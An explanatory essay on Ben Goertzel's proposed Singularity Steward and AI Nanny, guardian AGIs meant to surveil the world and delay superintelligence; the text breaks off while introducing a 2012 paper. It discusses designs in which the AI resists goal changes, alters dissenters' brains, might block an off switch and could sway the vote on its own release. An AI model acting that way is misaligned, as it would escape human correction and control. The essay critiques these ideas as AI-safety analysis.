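# Ben Goertzel's Singularity Steward: A Proposed Guardian AGI to Delay Superintelligence

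## What problem was the Singularity Steward meant to solve?

The Singularity Steward is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, somewhat smarter than people and with no drive to improve itself, that would guard humanity by watching for dangerous technologies and stopping anyone from developing them. One technology it would delay is superintelligence, a machine mind far beyond human ability. Ben Goertzel proposed the Steward in his essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, dated 17 February 2004, and later returned to a similar design, the "AI Nanny", in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012).

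Goertzel is an American AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics. In 2004 he and his collaborators were building Novamente, an AI system they hoped would one day think as broadly as a person. Many of the essay's ideas took shape in conversation, partly on the AGI email list and on SL4, a futurist list that belonged to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Several of the positions Goertzel argues with in the essay come from people who posted there.

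Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can think and learn across as wide a range of subjects as a person. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for handling such machines, contrasts it with "narrow" AI that can only play chess or do arithmetic. The Singularity is a point at which AI drives technological progress too fast for people to follow, with radical inventions arriving daily or hourly. Goertzel uses a wider term, Transcension, borrowed from a novel by Damien Broderick, for any fundamental change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about, fast or slow. A Singularity is therefore one kind of Transcension. Goertzel thought a Singularity extremely likely but wanted arguments that would mostly hold at any speed. In practice, the speed affects how urgent the issue is, since nobody needs to worry now about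 a Transcension 10,000 years away.

Goertzel was unsure whether anyone could steer a Transcension. The world afterwards might depend on the path people take to it, mind and reality might settle into the same state whatever people do, or humans might join a domain that other minds already occupy. He had no idea how to weigh these possibilities. Seeking one kind of Transcension over another makes sense only if the path matters. Otherwise, people can choose only whether to have one at all.

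### Six responses to dangerous technology

The nearer danger is people with better tools. Goertzel chiefly had in mind a molecular assembler, which would build objects molecule by molecule, and an advanced genetic engineering laboratory. As such technology improves, people need less skill to do enormous harm. Eventually someone of moderate intelligence could destroy all life on Earth, and Goertzel thought it quite possible that someone would. If the method were easy enough, it would take only one person who wanted to do it.

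One of the six responses Goertzel listed was renouncing advanced technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000. Goertzel was highly sceptical, because each small advance brings practical benefits, most people won't give up what they enjoy, and a minority who abstain won't alter the course of development. He thought radical opponents of technology were more likely to force renunciation, through terrorism severe enough to wreck civilization, than humanity was to choose it. A decade later, Sotala and Yampolskiy reached much the same conclusion, finding no historical precedent for people permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology like AGI.

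Changing human culture so that fewer people feel the impulse to destroy is no more promising. Goertzel grew up among Marxists and finds it hard to be optimistic about perfecting humanity by social means. In his view, violence, dishonesty and paranoia have biological roots that education can't change. He rates altering genes or the brain among the responses most likely to succeed, and Sotala and Yampolskiy list a similar proposal called "moral enhancement". But the whole human race would have to be altered, and a great many people think this is a bad idea and are unlikely to change their minds.

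AGI avoids that trouble, because a small group can build it and it can then affect everyone, including people who dislike it. Goertzel couldn't say whether AGI was technically easier than re-engineering the brain, so this advantage does most of the work in his comparison. It is an uncomfortable advantage, since what recommends AGI here is that nobody else need agree to it. (He does say, later in the essay, that he would rather persuade people by education than launch a Transcension against their will.)

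Goertzel saw two ways to use AGI against the danger. The first was to create AGIs less destructively irrational than humans and let them take primary power over other radical technologies. The second was to create AGIs that are smarter than humans but not inclined to improve themselves, and have them prevent humans from being destructive or gaining control of potentially destructive technologies. Under the second option, human life would stay roughly as it is while the AGIs and selected humans researched Transcension technologies very slowly. Goertzel calls this policy Cautious Developmentalism.

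Goertzel's idea for the Steward grows out of his discussion of technological and cultural safeguards, which he rates as only somewhat plausible. Nuclear weapons show how a safeguard can work, since fissile material is hard to obtain. But every dangerous technology would need a similar barrier, because a single one without it could wipe out humanity. Since technology is advancing and spreading so quickly, Goertzel concludes that safeguards could work only under a worldwide police state that watches everybody. He doubts that even this would hold, because rebel hackers and terrorists would develop countermeasures.

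The watchers would therefore need far more advanced technology than the people they watch. Someone would first have to create such a technology, whether AGI, nanotechnology or biotechnology that raises intelligence. A limited group would then keep it to themselves and use it to monitor everyone else, specifically to prevent any other technology that threatens human survival.

By this stage the safeguard is close to a government, and Goertzel himself raises the comparison with Orwell's Big Brother. His defence is that it need only control actions that put the human race at risk, although he soon extends this to scanning brains for dangerous thoughts. He suggests "Singularity Steward" as a better name, since the entity would guide humanity as wisely as possible towards a Transcension, or away from one that looked likely to turn out badly. He then says he suspects it would need an AGI brain,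 and the need to interpret surveillance data on the whole world gives this some support. The Steward is thus a system of universal safeguards run by a guardian AGI.

### The rival option and its ethics

A guardian like this would also deal with a danger from AI itself. An AGI could rewrite its own program, including the parts that set its goals or its intelligence, and use each gain in intelligence to make the next. Goertzel (2002) had already discussed this "hard takeoff", which believers expected to last anywhere from minutes to years. Nobody knew what would happen to the machine's goals after many rewrites. The Steward would avoid the problem by staying as it is, and it would stop people from building machines that rewrite themselves.

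The other option in the 2004 essay is to study the risks, then build the self-modifying AGI anyway and start it off with good values. Goertzel half-jokingly called the Steward "AI Big Brother" and the self-improving machine "AI Buddha." The AI Buddha would follow an ethical principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which he developed by fixing the flaws in a simpler one.

The simplest candidate goal is to maximize the total happiness in the universe. Goertzel argues that even with a perfect definition of happiness, the best possible universe might then be a single unchanging wave of bliss, with no thought, life or people in it. He calls this problem the "universal orgasm". To avoid it, he adds growth, which he defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Static bliss no longer qualifies because it produces nothing new. One can't always maximize both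 happiness and growth, so in practice one maximizes a weighted average, and different weights lead to different worlds.

An AGI that valued only happiness and growth might serve those aims better by replacing humans, who are far from maximally happy. Goertzel accepts that it could painlessly annihilate unhappy or unproductive minds and put improved ones in their place. He therefore adds choice as a third value, meaning that sentient beings should be able to decide their own destiny, even if they decide on misery or stagnation. He thinks moderate compassion then follows without being added separately, because an AGI that values choice has a reason to help a struggling mind instead of dissolving it.

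Put as a formula (he gives it only in words), the AGI would maximize something like

*aH + bG + cC*

where *H*, *G* and *C* stand for the happiness, growth and choice in the universe and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. Goertzel doesn't supply the weights. He does explain why choice is one term in the sum and not an absolute commandment. Wills conflict, so no arrangement can give every being its way, and where two beings clash the AGI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall.

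Goertzel also considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts. One drawback he saw was that if every mind in a universe retired to a private video game, their wishes would never conflict, and the principle would be fully satisfied even if the minds stayed unhappy and stagnant forever.

Goertzel writes that a superhuman AI would still respect the choices of people who want to remain human, and would figure those choices into the equation. A right to stay human would hold whatever the AI could gain by breaking it, but if the AI only weighs people's choices, a large enough gain in happiness and growth could outweigh them. His rule for conflicts suggests this weaker promise, which is less reassuring for humans than it first sounds. He also doesn't treat preserving what already exists as a basic value. When Philip Sutton, who read an earlier draft, pointed out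 the omission, Goertzel replied that it wasn't very important to him personally.

On why he chose these values and no others, Goertzel held that reason can't choose one's ultimate premises. Seven years later, in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*, Goertzel (2011) admitted that he had never had a crisp explanation, and offered one. In it, growth turns present possibility into future actuality, and choice turns future possibility into present actuality. Joy, he wrote, "just is". This explains growth and choice neatly but hardly explains joy, the value he started from.

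### Would the values last?

None of this helps if the AGI discards its principle on the way to superintelligence. Goertzel conjectures that the more abstract a principle is, the more likely it is to survive repeated self-modification. He divides ethics into three layers, from most to least abstract: principles, the ethical systems that serve those principles in a particular setting, and specific rules. He sees modern American ethics as a network of compromises that will look rather different in a couple of hundred years, whether or not the Transcension happens. A rule such as "be nice to humans" gets its meaning from such a system and will probably disappear with it. Abstract principles such as joy, growth and choice could instead take on new meanings as minds changed.

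He supports this with the mathematical idea of an attractor, a pattern that a dynamical system tends to fall into from many starting points. Growth seems to him to be an attractor of the universe, since new patterns give rise to further patterns. He suspects that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will best retain principles of this sort.

The conjecture set Goertzel against Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to stay benevolent to humans even as it becomes superintelligent. In 2002, Goertzel summarized Yudkowsky as reasoning that an AI with Friendliness as its top goal would modify itself in ways that made it more Friendly. Goertzel replied that in minds generally, abstract concepts control concrete ones. Because Friendliness to humans is a concrete value, he argued, a design that puts it at the top reverses this order, and self-modification would soon overturn it.

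By 2004 Goertzel strongly suspected that no AGI could radically improve itself and still believe in "humaneness", Yudkowsky's word for what humans, at their best, wish they were. He also doubted the standard itself, because most people would count belief in God as a good part of human nature, and he did not want to pass that belief on to machines. Yudkowsky objected that a draft of the essay didn't do his theory justice, and Goertzel conceded that he wasn't certain he fully understood it.

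Goertzel supported his conjecture only with intuition. He could not test it because no self-modifying AGI existed, though he looked forward to trying the idea on simple ones. Yudkowsky's argument at least includes a mechanism, in which the AGI's goal guides the changes that might threaten it. Goertzel's argument rests on a model of the mind that he called a hypothesis, and he said that what would happen to an AGI's values after many revisions was "anybody's guess".

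Some of Goertzel's own remarks also count against it. He thought an AI was unlikely to seize everything unless someone programmed it with a lust for power, but he granted that such a lust would quite likely persist because it is simple and abstract. If so, abstraction preserves bad goals as well as good ones. In 2002 he had also sorted values by how easily he could wire them into an AGI. He rated creating new patterns as easy, because a programmer can define it mathematically, and the happiness of other beings as hard, because the system must first learn what happiness is. He expected the hard values to drift more. By that ranking, an AGI's drive to create patterns is likely to outlast its concern for happiness, and it would then keep creating them without caring whether anyone enjoys them.

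A principle could also stay unchanged and still have terrible results. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the view that all existing moral theories are too simple and leave out much of what people value. In their example, a machine with the goal of satisfying human preferences might alter people's brains until they wanted only what was easiest to supply. Goertzel's principle has three parts rather than one, but it is still very short.

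Goertzel never promised that the Steward would keep humans safe. Eight months after the essay, Goertzel (2004), in *Universal Ethics*, still held freedom, growth and joy as his values, but saw little hope that an unboundedly powerful AI would care more than slightly about humans in particular. He suggested making slight care enough by ensuring that the AI has so much of the universe to play in that it needn't clear humans out of the way. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, still thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness to humans.

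Even so, Goertzel tentatively preferred the self-improving AGI, his AI Buddha, which he found more appealing but also riskier than the Steward, his AI Big Brother. The Steward was "not terribly appealing" to him because it conflicted with growth, choice and happiness, the values he had spent most of the essay defending. But he respected it as a logical and consistent possibility, and he thought it would be much easier to engineer because the machine only has to stay the same. He allowed that it might well be the best option if researchers could not develop a confident theory of what repeated self-improvement does to an AGI quickly enough.

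## How would the Steward work, and who would decide when its guard ends?

Goertzel wanted the Steward's goal system to keep both humanity and the machine itself as unchanged as possible. He allowed for local improvements to the human condition, such as less disease, less starvation and longer lives.

Enforcing that would take a machine smarter than the people it guards. Goertzel is a little unclear about how much smarter, since he asks for one "significantly smarter than humans, at least in some ways" and shortly afterwards for one only a bit smarter. A Steward that far surpassed people at analysing surveillance data and was slightly better at everything else would fit both descriptions.

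The Steward would use this data to work out who was plotting against the established order and whose thinking might lead to dangerous technologies. With help from human scientists, it might also learn to scan brains all over the world in real time. It would look for murderous thoughts and thoughts about molecular assemblers, self-modifying AI or any being intelligent enough to compete with the Steward. The ban on competitors makes sense, because an equally intelligent rival could defeat the Steward. But "the established order" covers far more than human survival, which was all Goertzel had first wanted the Steward to protect. A plan to overthrow a government would count as a plot against that order, and a plan to replace the Steward with a better one might too.

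In extreme cases the Steward might forcibly alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. Goertzel calls this fascistic, but he thinks it may be the best option if the alternative is a dangerous Singularity that nobody has thought through. He argues that people aren't safe now, and that keeping all of today's freedoms would leave massive destruction possible once technology advances a little further. This argument supports strong measures in general, but it gives less support to altering brains, because a guard that can read researchers' plans as they form could take away their computers instead.

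The Steward wouldn't need to be autonomous, and Goertzel thought it natural for the machine to depend on humans for its survival. He doesn't explain how, but presumably people would supply its power and maintain its hardware. This would give the people who did that work some control over the Steward, but anyone planning to stop this work would look to it much like a plotter.

Finally, the Steward would not improve itself unless an external threat appeared, such as an alien invasion. For this exception to work, the engineers would have to leave the Steward able to modify itself and trust it to recognize a real emergency. Even if it defeated the threat, people would then be living under a self-modified AGI, with the uncertainty about its goals that the design was meant to avoid.

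### Why a fixed machine is easier to build

Each time an AGI rewrites itself, it risks losing its original goals, which may be why Goertzel calls a machine that stays the same "a much easier problem". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a self-improving AGI has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals intact in each rewrite, independent of the others. Its chance of still having those goals after 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The Steward doesn't rewrite itself, so it avoids this accumulating risk. Its engineers can also test the same machine that they later switch on, whereas a self-improving AGI soon becomes something its engineers neither designed nor tested.

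The Steward's goals could also change without being rewritten. Goertzel (2002) had argued that an AGI with moral rules programmed into it might delete them or reinterpret their words. A ban on self-modification prevents only the deletion. The Steward would have to keep learning, if only to recognize technologies that didn't exist when its engineers built it, and its idea of what counts as dangerous would change as it learned. In 2002 Goertzel also thought that intelligence depends on fluidity and self-organization and can't run on fixed rules. He considered an AGI that supported rigid rules conceivable but unlikely. The Steward of 2004, with its hard-wired control code, seems to need something close to that design.

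The engineers would also have to give the Steward good values before fixing those values in place. Goertzel recommends a mixture of programming and upbringing for any ethical AGI, including one version of the Steward. Teachers would set the young AI an example, scold it when it behaved badly, and spend a good part of their time studying and adjusting the inside of its "brain". They would have to teach it at least one specific ethical system as well as abstract principles.

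A fixed machine has an advantage here because it might keep even a specific rule like "be nice to humans". But it would also keep its teachers' mistakes and the morality of their time, so it could end up guarding people whose values it no longer shared.

### Life under the Steward

Goertzel thought a society under the Steward could be a utopia. Careful technological development would provide cheap power and food and effective medicine, and people freed from economic need could reorganize society completely. Small city-states might cover the Earth, each made up of like-minded people living as they chose. The Steward would protect them from nature and from one another. Within its restrictions, people could exercise free will as much as they liked, perhaps refining it through something like Buddhist mental discipline. Growth could continue spectacularly in safe directions such as mathematics,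 music and art.

This attractive picture would not keep the human condition roughly as it is. A machine with the goal of keeping people the same might well try to prevent a complete rearrangement of society, so its builders would have to specify which features of human life it should preserve. Whether they included nations, jobs or the present human lifespan would greatly affect how people lived.

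Goertzel compares his utopia with Jack Williamson's 1949 novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots spread from planet to planet under orders to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots forbid anything with the slightest risk, and when one character's wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that wipes her mind and leaves her content. Goertzel blames the tragedy on the robots' values, which gave infinite weight to happiness and none to human will. He replies that a Steward could value free will as much as happiness or more, and interfere only with choices that seemed plausibly likely to endanger the whole human race.

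That would rule out the drug, but it might not stop the restrictions from spreading. The humanoids also go wrong by counting almost everything as "harm", and a Steward could interpret "plausibly likely" just as broadly. For example, Goertzel lists mathematics among the safe directions for growth, yet a year earlier, in *Mindplexes*, he had named a fuller understanding of the mathematics of cognition as one reason why AGI had become feasible. A cautious Steward could therefore reasonably decide that some theorems were too dangerous to think about.

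### The release rule

The Steward's slow research with selected scientists could lead to a Transcension, but its control code would allow one only if the Steward and the vast majority of human beings agreed to it. Goertzel thought this could conceivably be the best and safest path.

He doesn't go through the possible outcomes, but with two parties who can each say yes or no there are four:

| The Steward | The vast majority of humans | Result |
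|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A move towards Transcension |
| Yes | No | Status quo |
| No | Yes | Status quo |
| No | No | Status quo |

So three of the four combinations leave things as they are. There is a good argument for this bias, since people can correct a mistaken refusal later but probably can't correct a mistaken Transcension. The rule also prevents the Steward from launching a Transcension without people's agreement, which matters to anyone who wants to remain human.

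It would be troubling if the Steward refused a Transcension that nearly everyone wanted. It would always have a reason to refuse, because its goal is to keep humanity as it is and a Transcension, by definition, changes the nature of life and mind. Even if further research showed that a particular Transcension would turn out very well, the Steward would still count the change against it, so people could wait 1,000 years, vote again and still be refused.

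A Steward built to be the wise guide that Goertzel also describes could approve a self-improving AGI. But it would first have to predict what that AGI would become and judge whether the result was good, and the reason to build a Steward is that nobody knows how to do this. In the most extreme form of Cautious Developmentalism, the present generation leaves its descendants to choose how to approach a Transcension. If the present generation writes the Steward's goals, it makes part of that choice for them.

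In 2004, Goertzel set no date for the guard to end (his later AI Nanny has a limit of 200 years) and gave people no procedure for overruling or dismissing the Steward. In 2012, he still listed forestalling the Singularity forever as one purpose such a machine might serve.

Goertzel gave no number for the "vast majority" required in the human vote. If it meant 90 per cent, slightly more than a tenth of humanity could block a Transcension indefinitely. He expected resistance, pointing out that the US government had outlawed hallucinogens and many kinds of stem cell research, and that lawsuits had plagued Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.

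He proposed looking for a Transcension that more people could accept. If a slightly different version is also very good and much easier to sell, he reasoned, it is the better one to pursue because it is more likely to be achieved. His example was a Transcension that follows Voluntary Joyous Growth but makes every possible effort to let people go on living on Earth as they do now. However, he doubted that anyone could guarantee this after the Transcension. He was unwilling to lie about it, so he hoped to persuade people that the rewards justified the risk. He was fairly optimistic because people have eventually embraced nearly every technology.

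The two votes wouldn't be independent either. The Steward would run the experiments that voters needed to know about, and it would watch anyone who acted on their enthusiasm for self-modifying AI. If the public voted no, it would be hard to tell how much the Steward had influenced the result.

### Who would build it?

Goertzel worried most about politics. He thought that if anyone ever built a Steward, it would most likely be a power bloc pursuing its own interests, and he found it hard to estimate the odds that such a bloc would use the machine to create a utopia. He wondered whether politics might change once technology had drastically reduced scarcity, but he didn't rely on it.

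Goertzel saw two ways to get a Steward that worked. People could make the world's cultural and political systems more rational and ethical, or a relatively small group with good intentions could build it and put it into operation. The group might be an international team of scientists, or it might work within the United Nations or a national government. He noted that the two routes could be combined.

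Reforming the world's institutions fits poorly with Goertzel's doubts, earlier in the same essay, about improving humanity by social means. The small group is more practical, but a team inside a national government is hard to tell apart from the power bloc he feared. He also opposes letting one person or a tiny research team choose the ethical principle that guides a Transcension. He isn't sure that American-style democracy is the best alternative, and he leaves the question for another essay.

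By 2012 the unease had grown, and Goertzel and Pitt were strongly sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the elites are "genuine saints". They argued that restricting a powerful AGI to a small group gives no reliable protection, because outsiders can take it by force, rivals can subvert the group's leaders, and a member can defect for money or power. They leaned towards open development, partly because more people looking at a program find more of its faults. This matters especially for a Steward, because any undiscovered fault would remain for as long as it ran.

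They admit that open development also has an obvious risk, since terrorists could copy the project and build something terrible. The conflict is sharper with a Steward because the scheme depends on a limited class of people keeping the advanced technology to themselves. If everyone has the code, a second group can build another Steward with different loyalties. Public review would therefore have to happen before the machine was powerful enough to be worth stealing, and nobody can be sure when that is.

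### The Global Brain Mindplex

One version of the Steward might ease the political problem by involving everybody. It draws on the Global Brain, the idea that people, computers and communication networks are coming to form a single distributed mind. Goertzel had earlier used "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky suggested to him, for a system of minds that each keep their own consciousness and control while the whole also has its own. Both levels of a mindplex are powerful and neither dominates, whereas in a human mind the whole dominates its parts and in a society the individuals dominate the group.

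In the 2004 essay, the Global Brain Mindplex is an AGI that gathers the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combines them into deeper ones, and feeds these back to people, whose new thoughts it then gathers. The idea excited Goertzel in the late 1990s, but he later found it dull compared with a full Transcension, until he noticed that it could serve as a Steward. He hoped it might create the rational and ethical institutions that people had failed to create alone. Its goal, slightly different from the plain Steward's, would be to advocate Voluntary Joyous Growth while avoiding a premature Transcension. Since "premature" implies that a right time may come, this version has less reason to refuse Transcension forever.

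The Mindplex might produce better institutions, but a small group would have to build it before those institutions existed. Goertzel says this would take people with a lot of money, a great capacity for coordinated work and genuinely broad-minded intentions, and he could only hope that such a group would emerge.

A Mindplex could also have great influence over what people think. Goertzel's example is Novamente, his AI system, whose copies would exchange knowledge directly using shared vocabularies held on special servers. If each server became a full mind with its own goals, it would continually nudge the thinking of the whole community by shaping the language they all used. A global Mindplex wouldn't force anybody to take part in its activities, but people would have to do so if they wanted to use the same databases, mailing lists and vocabularies as everyone else. Under the release rule,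 the Steward would therefore help to form the opinion whose agreement it needed, so agreement between the two parties might reflect little more than the Steward's own view.

Goertzel and Pitt suggested collecting human values more carefully, for example by asking people how they would act in hypothetical situations, or through open drafting. The New Zealand Police tried open drafting in 2007, when they invited the public to help write a new Policing Act on a wiki. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a blend of views in which each party could recognize enough of its own position, rather than an average. Their model was the long joint exploration of possible futures that helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid. They conceded that the internet mostly works against this kind of exchange, because people gather with those who agree with them and send very short messages. An AGI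 might moderate better discussions, but it would again be shaping the views it collected.

Keeping the program and goals the same might not be enough to keep a mind fed by all human thought fixed. Goertzel explains that in Novamente, the meaning of an item in memory consists largely of its relationships with other items. Billions of people would be altering those relationships every day, so the instruction to avoid a premature Transcension could keep its wording while "premature" gradually came to mean something else. The Mindplex might also become more intelligent without changing its own code, because more people joined it or had better ideas.

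In 2003 Goertzel hoped that AGIs at the centre of the Global Brain would be inclined to improve their own intelligence rather than stay fixed, and so propel themselves into the Singularity. In the 2004 essay he says that the Global Brain and the Steward "mesh perfectly well together", but he doesn't explain what became of that inclination. Combining them looks more like a trade-off. A Steward that listens to humanity is more likely to end its guard one day, but its builders can predict less about what it will do in the meantime.

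### The plan of 2004

Goertzel's plan calls for research before any Steward is built. Researchers would study AI below the human level and other Transcension technologies to learn how dangerous self-modifying AGI is. He wanted this done carefully but fast, because he expected profound trouble if humans got nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering first. The researchers would then present their findings to the human race and run an educational programme, so that as many informed people as possible could give their views.

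The next step depends on the findings. If self-modifying AGI looked too frightening, for instance because it tended toward megalomania, people would build the Steward, quite possibly as a Global Brain Mindplex. They would "try like hell" to keep politics from sabotaging it, and research on Transcension would continue very slowly. If the dangers seemed acceptable compared with humanity's other dangers, developers would instead create AGIs as fast as possible, teach them ethics and build ethical principles into their design. In either case, the last step is to hope for the best.

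Doing the research first is sensible because it avoids setting up a worldwide guard based on a guess. But the research would also bring self-modifying AGI closer, and the educational programme would tell the whole world about it, including the people a Steward would later have to stop. Goertzel also admits that experiments on simple systems have limited value, since a Transcension makes all earlier understanding obsolete. He doesn't specify how much danger would count as too frightening, or settle who would decide if the informed public disagreed.

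## How did the Steward become the AI Nanny, and what changed?

In September 2011, Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* again proposed a guardian AGI, this time with a date by which it would have to give up control. He named it after someone who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. The AI Nanny would delay the Singularity to give people time to work out what kind they wanted and how to build it.

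He doesn't mention the Steward or the 2004 essay in the article, and neither appears in the abstract of Goertzel's 2012 paper on the Nanny. The Nanny's descent from the Steward is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because both are AGIs, somewhat smarter than people, that watch the whole world, hold back from improving themselves and stop others from building dangerous technology.

Goertzel's opinion of the guardian had changed more than its basic design. In 2004 it was his fallback, but by 2011 he had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards thinking that it might be the best path. The idea still irritated him. He was now 44, and said he wouldn't have written the article at 22, when he was more of an idealist.

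He reached this view largely by rejecting the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up selected technologies and keeping the rest, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this without a Nanny. He thought giving up advanced technology altogether would fail because of rivalry between states. If the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, while a series of moderate ones might be enough for human-level AI and molecular assemblers. Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected machines to replace humanity and wanted people to see this as desirable. Goertzel replied that even a replacement wasn't guaranteed, since an accident could destroy all life and intelligence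 on Earth.

This list of alternatives is less complete than his 2004 list. It leaves out altering the human brain or genome to weaken the impulse to destroy, which he had rated among the most promising responses.

### The Nanny's design

Goertzel was sketching a general class of machines, not writing a specification. The Nanny would have access to surveillance systems online and in the physical world. It would control a massive contingent of robots, and would be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Its builders would program in seven:

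1. Strongly resist changing these goals.
2. Strongly resist any rapid change to its own general intelligence.
3. Within 200 years, give up control of the world to a more intelligent AI.
4. Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
6. Strongly resist doing anything whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
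7. Keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

The Steward and the Nanny compare as follows:

| | Singularity Steward (2004) | AI Nanny (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "A bit smarter" than humans | Perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes |
| Aim for human life | Keep it roughly as it is, with local improvements | Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity |
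| Means of control | Surveillance and, in extreme cases, altering brains | Surveillance and a large force of robots |
| Length of guard | No limit | 200 years |
| End of guard | A move towards Transcension, if the Steward and the vast majority of people agree | Handover to a more intelligent AI |
| Majority opinion | The vast majority must agree to a Transcension | A strong majority's likely opposition inhibits any action |
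| Misread goals | No procedure for correction | Openness to human suggestions |

The Nanny has no goal of keeping humanity the same, so it lacks the Steward's standing reason to refuse a Transcension. Its own work would greatly change human life. Ending involuntary death, for example, would make families, careers and inheritance very different.

The Steward was to depend on people for its survival, but a Nanny with robot factories could presumably maintain itself. It would also have a reason to prevent people from developing a reliable off switch, since that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.

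The Nanny's intelligence also makes it harder to correct. A machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes would be very good at spotting dangerous projects. But to be corrected, it would have to take objections seriously, and recognize the good ones, from people who understood the situation far less well than it did. Goertzel at least gives the Nanny a reason to listen, which he hadn't given the Steward.

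Public opinion restrains the Nanny in more decisions than it did the Steward, but more weakly. The Steward needed public agreement only for a Transcension, whereas the Nanny must consider likely opposition to everything it does. This might well rule out forcibly altering researchers' brains. However, the Nanny only has to avoid opposition from a "strong majority". If that means two thirds, a plan that 60 per cent of people oppose could go ahead.

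The Nanny must predict what people would think of an action if they knew about it in advance, but it doesn't have to hold a vote. The *Nanny AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, describes this as a reluctance to act against humanity's "extrapolated desires", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew or understood more. Goertzel's version is narrower because it assumes only that people know about the action. They might still misjudge its consequences, and their mistaken opposition would count.

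The Nanny can also become more intelligent over time, because its builders forbid only *rapid* changes to its intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence could be measured on a simple scale and the Nanny's grew by 1 per cent a year. After 200 years, it would be a little over seven times as intelligent (1.01^200), and very different from the machine its engineers tested.

### What the deadline changes

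The deadline reverses the Steward's bias towards the status quo. If the Nanny follows its goals, it gives up control on schedule unless something prevents it, so later generations don't need to persuade a reluctant guardian to do so.

A human nanny leaves when the children can run their own lives, but the AI Nanny hands the world to a more intelligent machine instead of returning control to people. Goertzel also compares the Nanny to government, which he considers unpleasant but necessary because of human nature. That comparison fits poorly with a temporary guardian, because human nature won't necessarily have improved in 200 years. If human nature is the reason for having a guardian, people may still need one then.

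The deadline might force the Nanny to hand over control before anyone knows how to build a safe successor. The handover goal, as written, requires the successor to be more intelligent but not to be kind or even interested in people, so a Nanny that took the deadline literally might hand the world to the first machine that qualified. If most people objected strongly, this goal would conflict with the goal of avoiding actions they oppose, and Goertzel doesn't say which should take priority.

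If the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel says one option is to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. This is sensible, but the builders would have to allow for it at the start. A Nanny that strongly resists changing its goals would also resist changing its deadline, and it could not hand over to an identical replacement because its successor must be more intelligent. Repeated renewals could also bring back the indefinite guardianship that the deadline removes, although people would at least have a chance to refuse each one.

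People might instead learn how to build a safe superintelligence early, say after 20 years. Goertzel accepts that they would then have to wait another 180, and recommends patience, since they would be living pleasantly and not dying under a Nanny that works well. It isn't clear why they should have to wait, because a goal of handing over *within* 200 years permits an earlier date. He calls the 200-year figure "somewhat arbitrary". Making the handover depend on a test of the successor would deal with both early and late discoveries better than a date does, but nobody yet knows what the test should contain.

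### The argument from five premises

Goertzel sets out his case for trying to build a Nanny in five premises. He describes four as empirical, meaning that they concern how the world is, and one as normative, meaning that it concerns what is desirable:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology. (Empirical)
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. (Empirical)
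3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters. (Empirical)
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a positive Singularity. (Empirical)
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable. (Normative)

Goertzel concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. He thinks recent trends strongly support the claims about technology and its dangers, and he considers the claim about difficulty common sense given current science. He says that all the empirical premises seem likely, though none is certain.

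Several premises can each be likely but unlikely to all be true. If each of the four empirical premises had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. But they aren't independent, since the three about technology and its dangers depend on much the same trends. If those three were either all true or all false, with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the figure would be 64 per cent.

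When Goertzel says nobody can halt technological progress, he must mean that *humans* can't do it unaided. Otherwise, it would seem that a Nanny couldn't hold back the Singularity either. And if very long restrictions are undesirable, the argument works only if 200 years doesn't count as very long, as perhaps it doesn't for people who no longer die of old age.

Even then, the conclusion needs a further premise about the Nanny itself. A Nanny could be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and still be impossible, arrive too late, or turn out to be a tyrant. Call the chance of catastrophe without a Nanny *d*, and the chance if people try to build one *n*, counting failed attempts and Nannies that go wrong. Trying is a good idea only if *n* is smaller than *d* by enough to justify two centuries under a machine's control. Goertzel recognizes this when he tells his critics that the question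 is whether the Nanny is better than the alternatives. But the five premises don't establish that it is, because they barely cover the danger from the Nanny, though they describe the danger of going without one in some detail.

### The Nanny as a "motivational defeater"

Goertzel presented the idea to an academic audience in January 2012, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. His paper was one of 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Chalmers argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human ("AI+") within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades of AI+.

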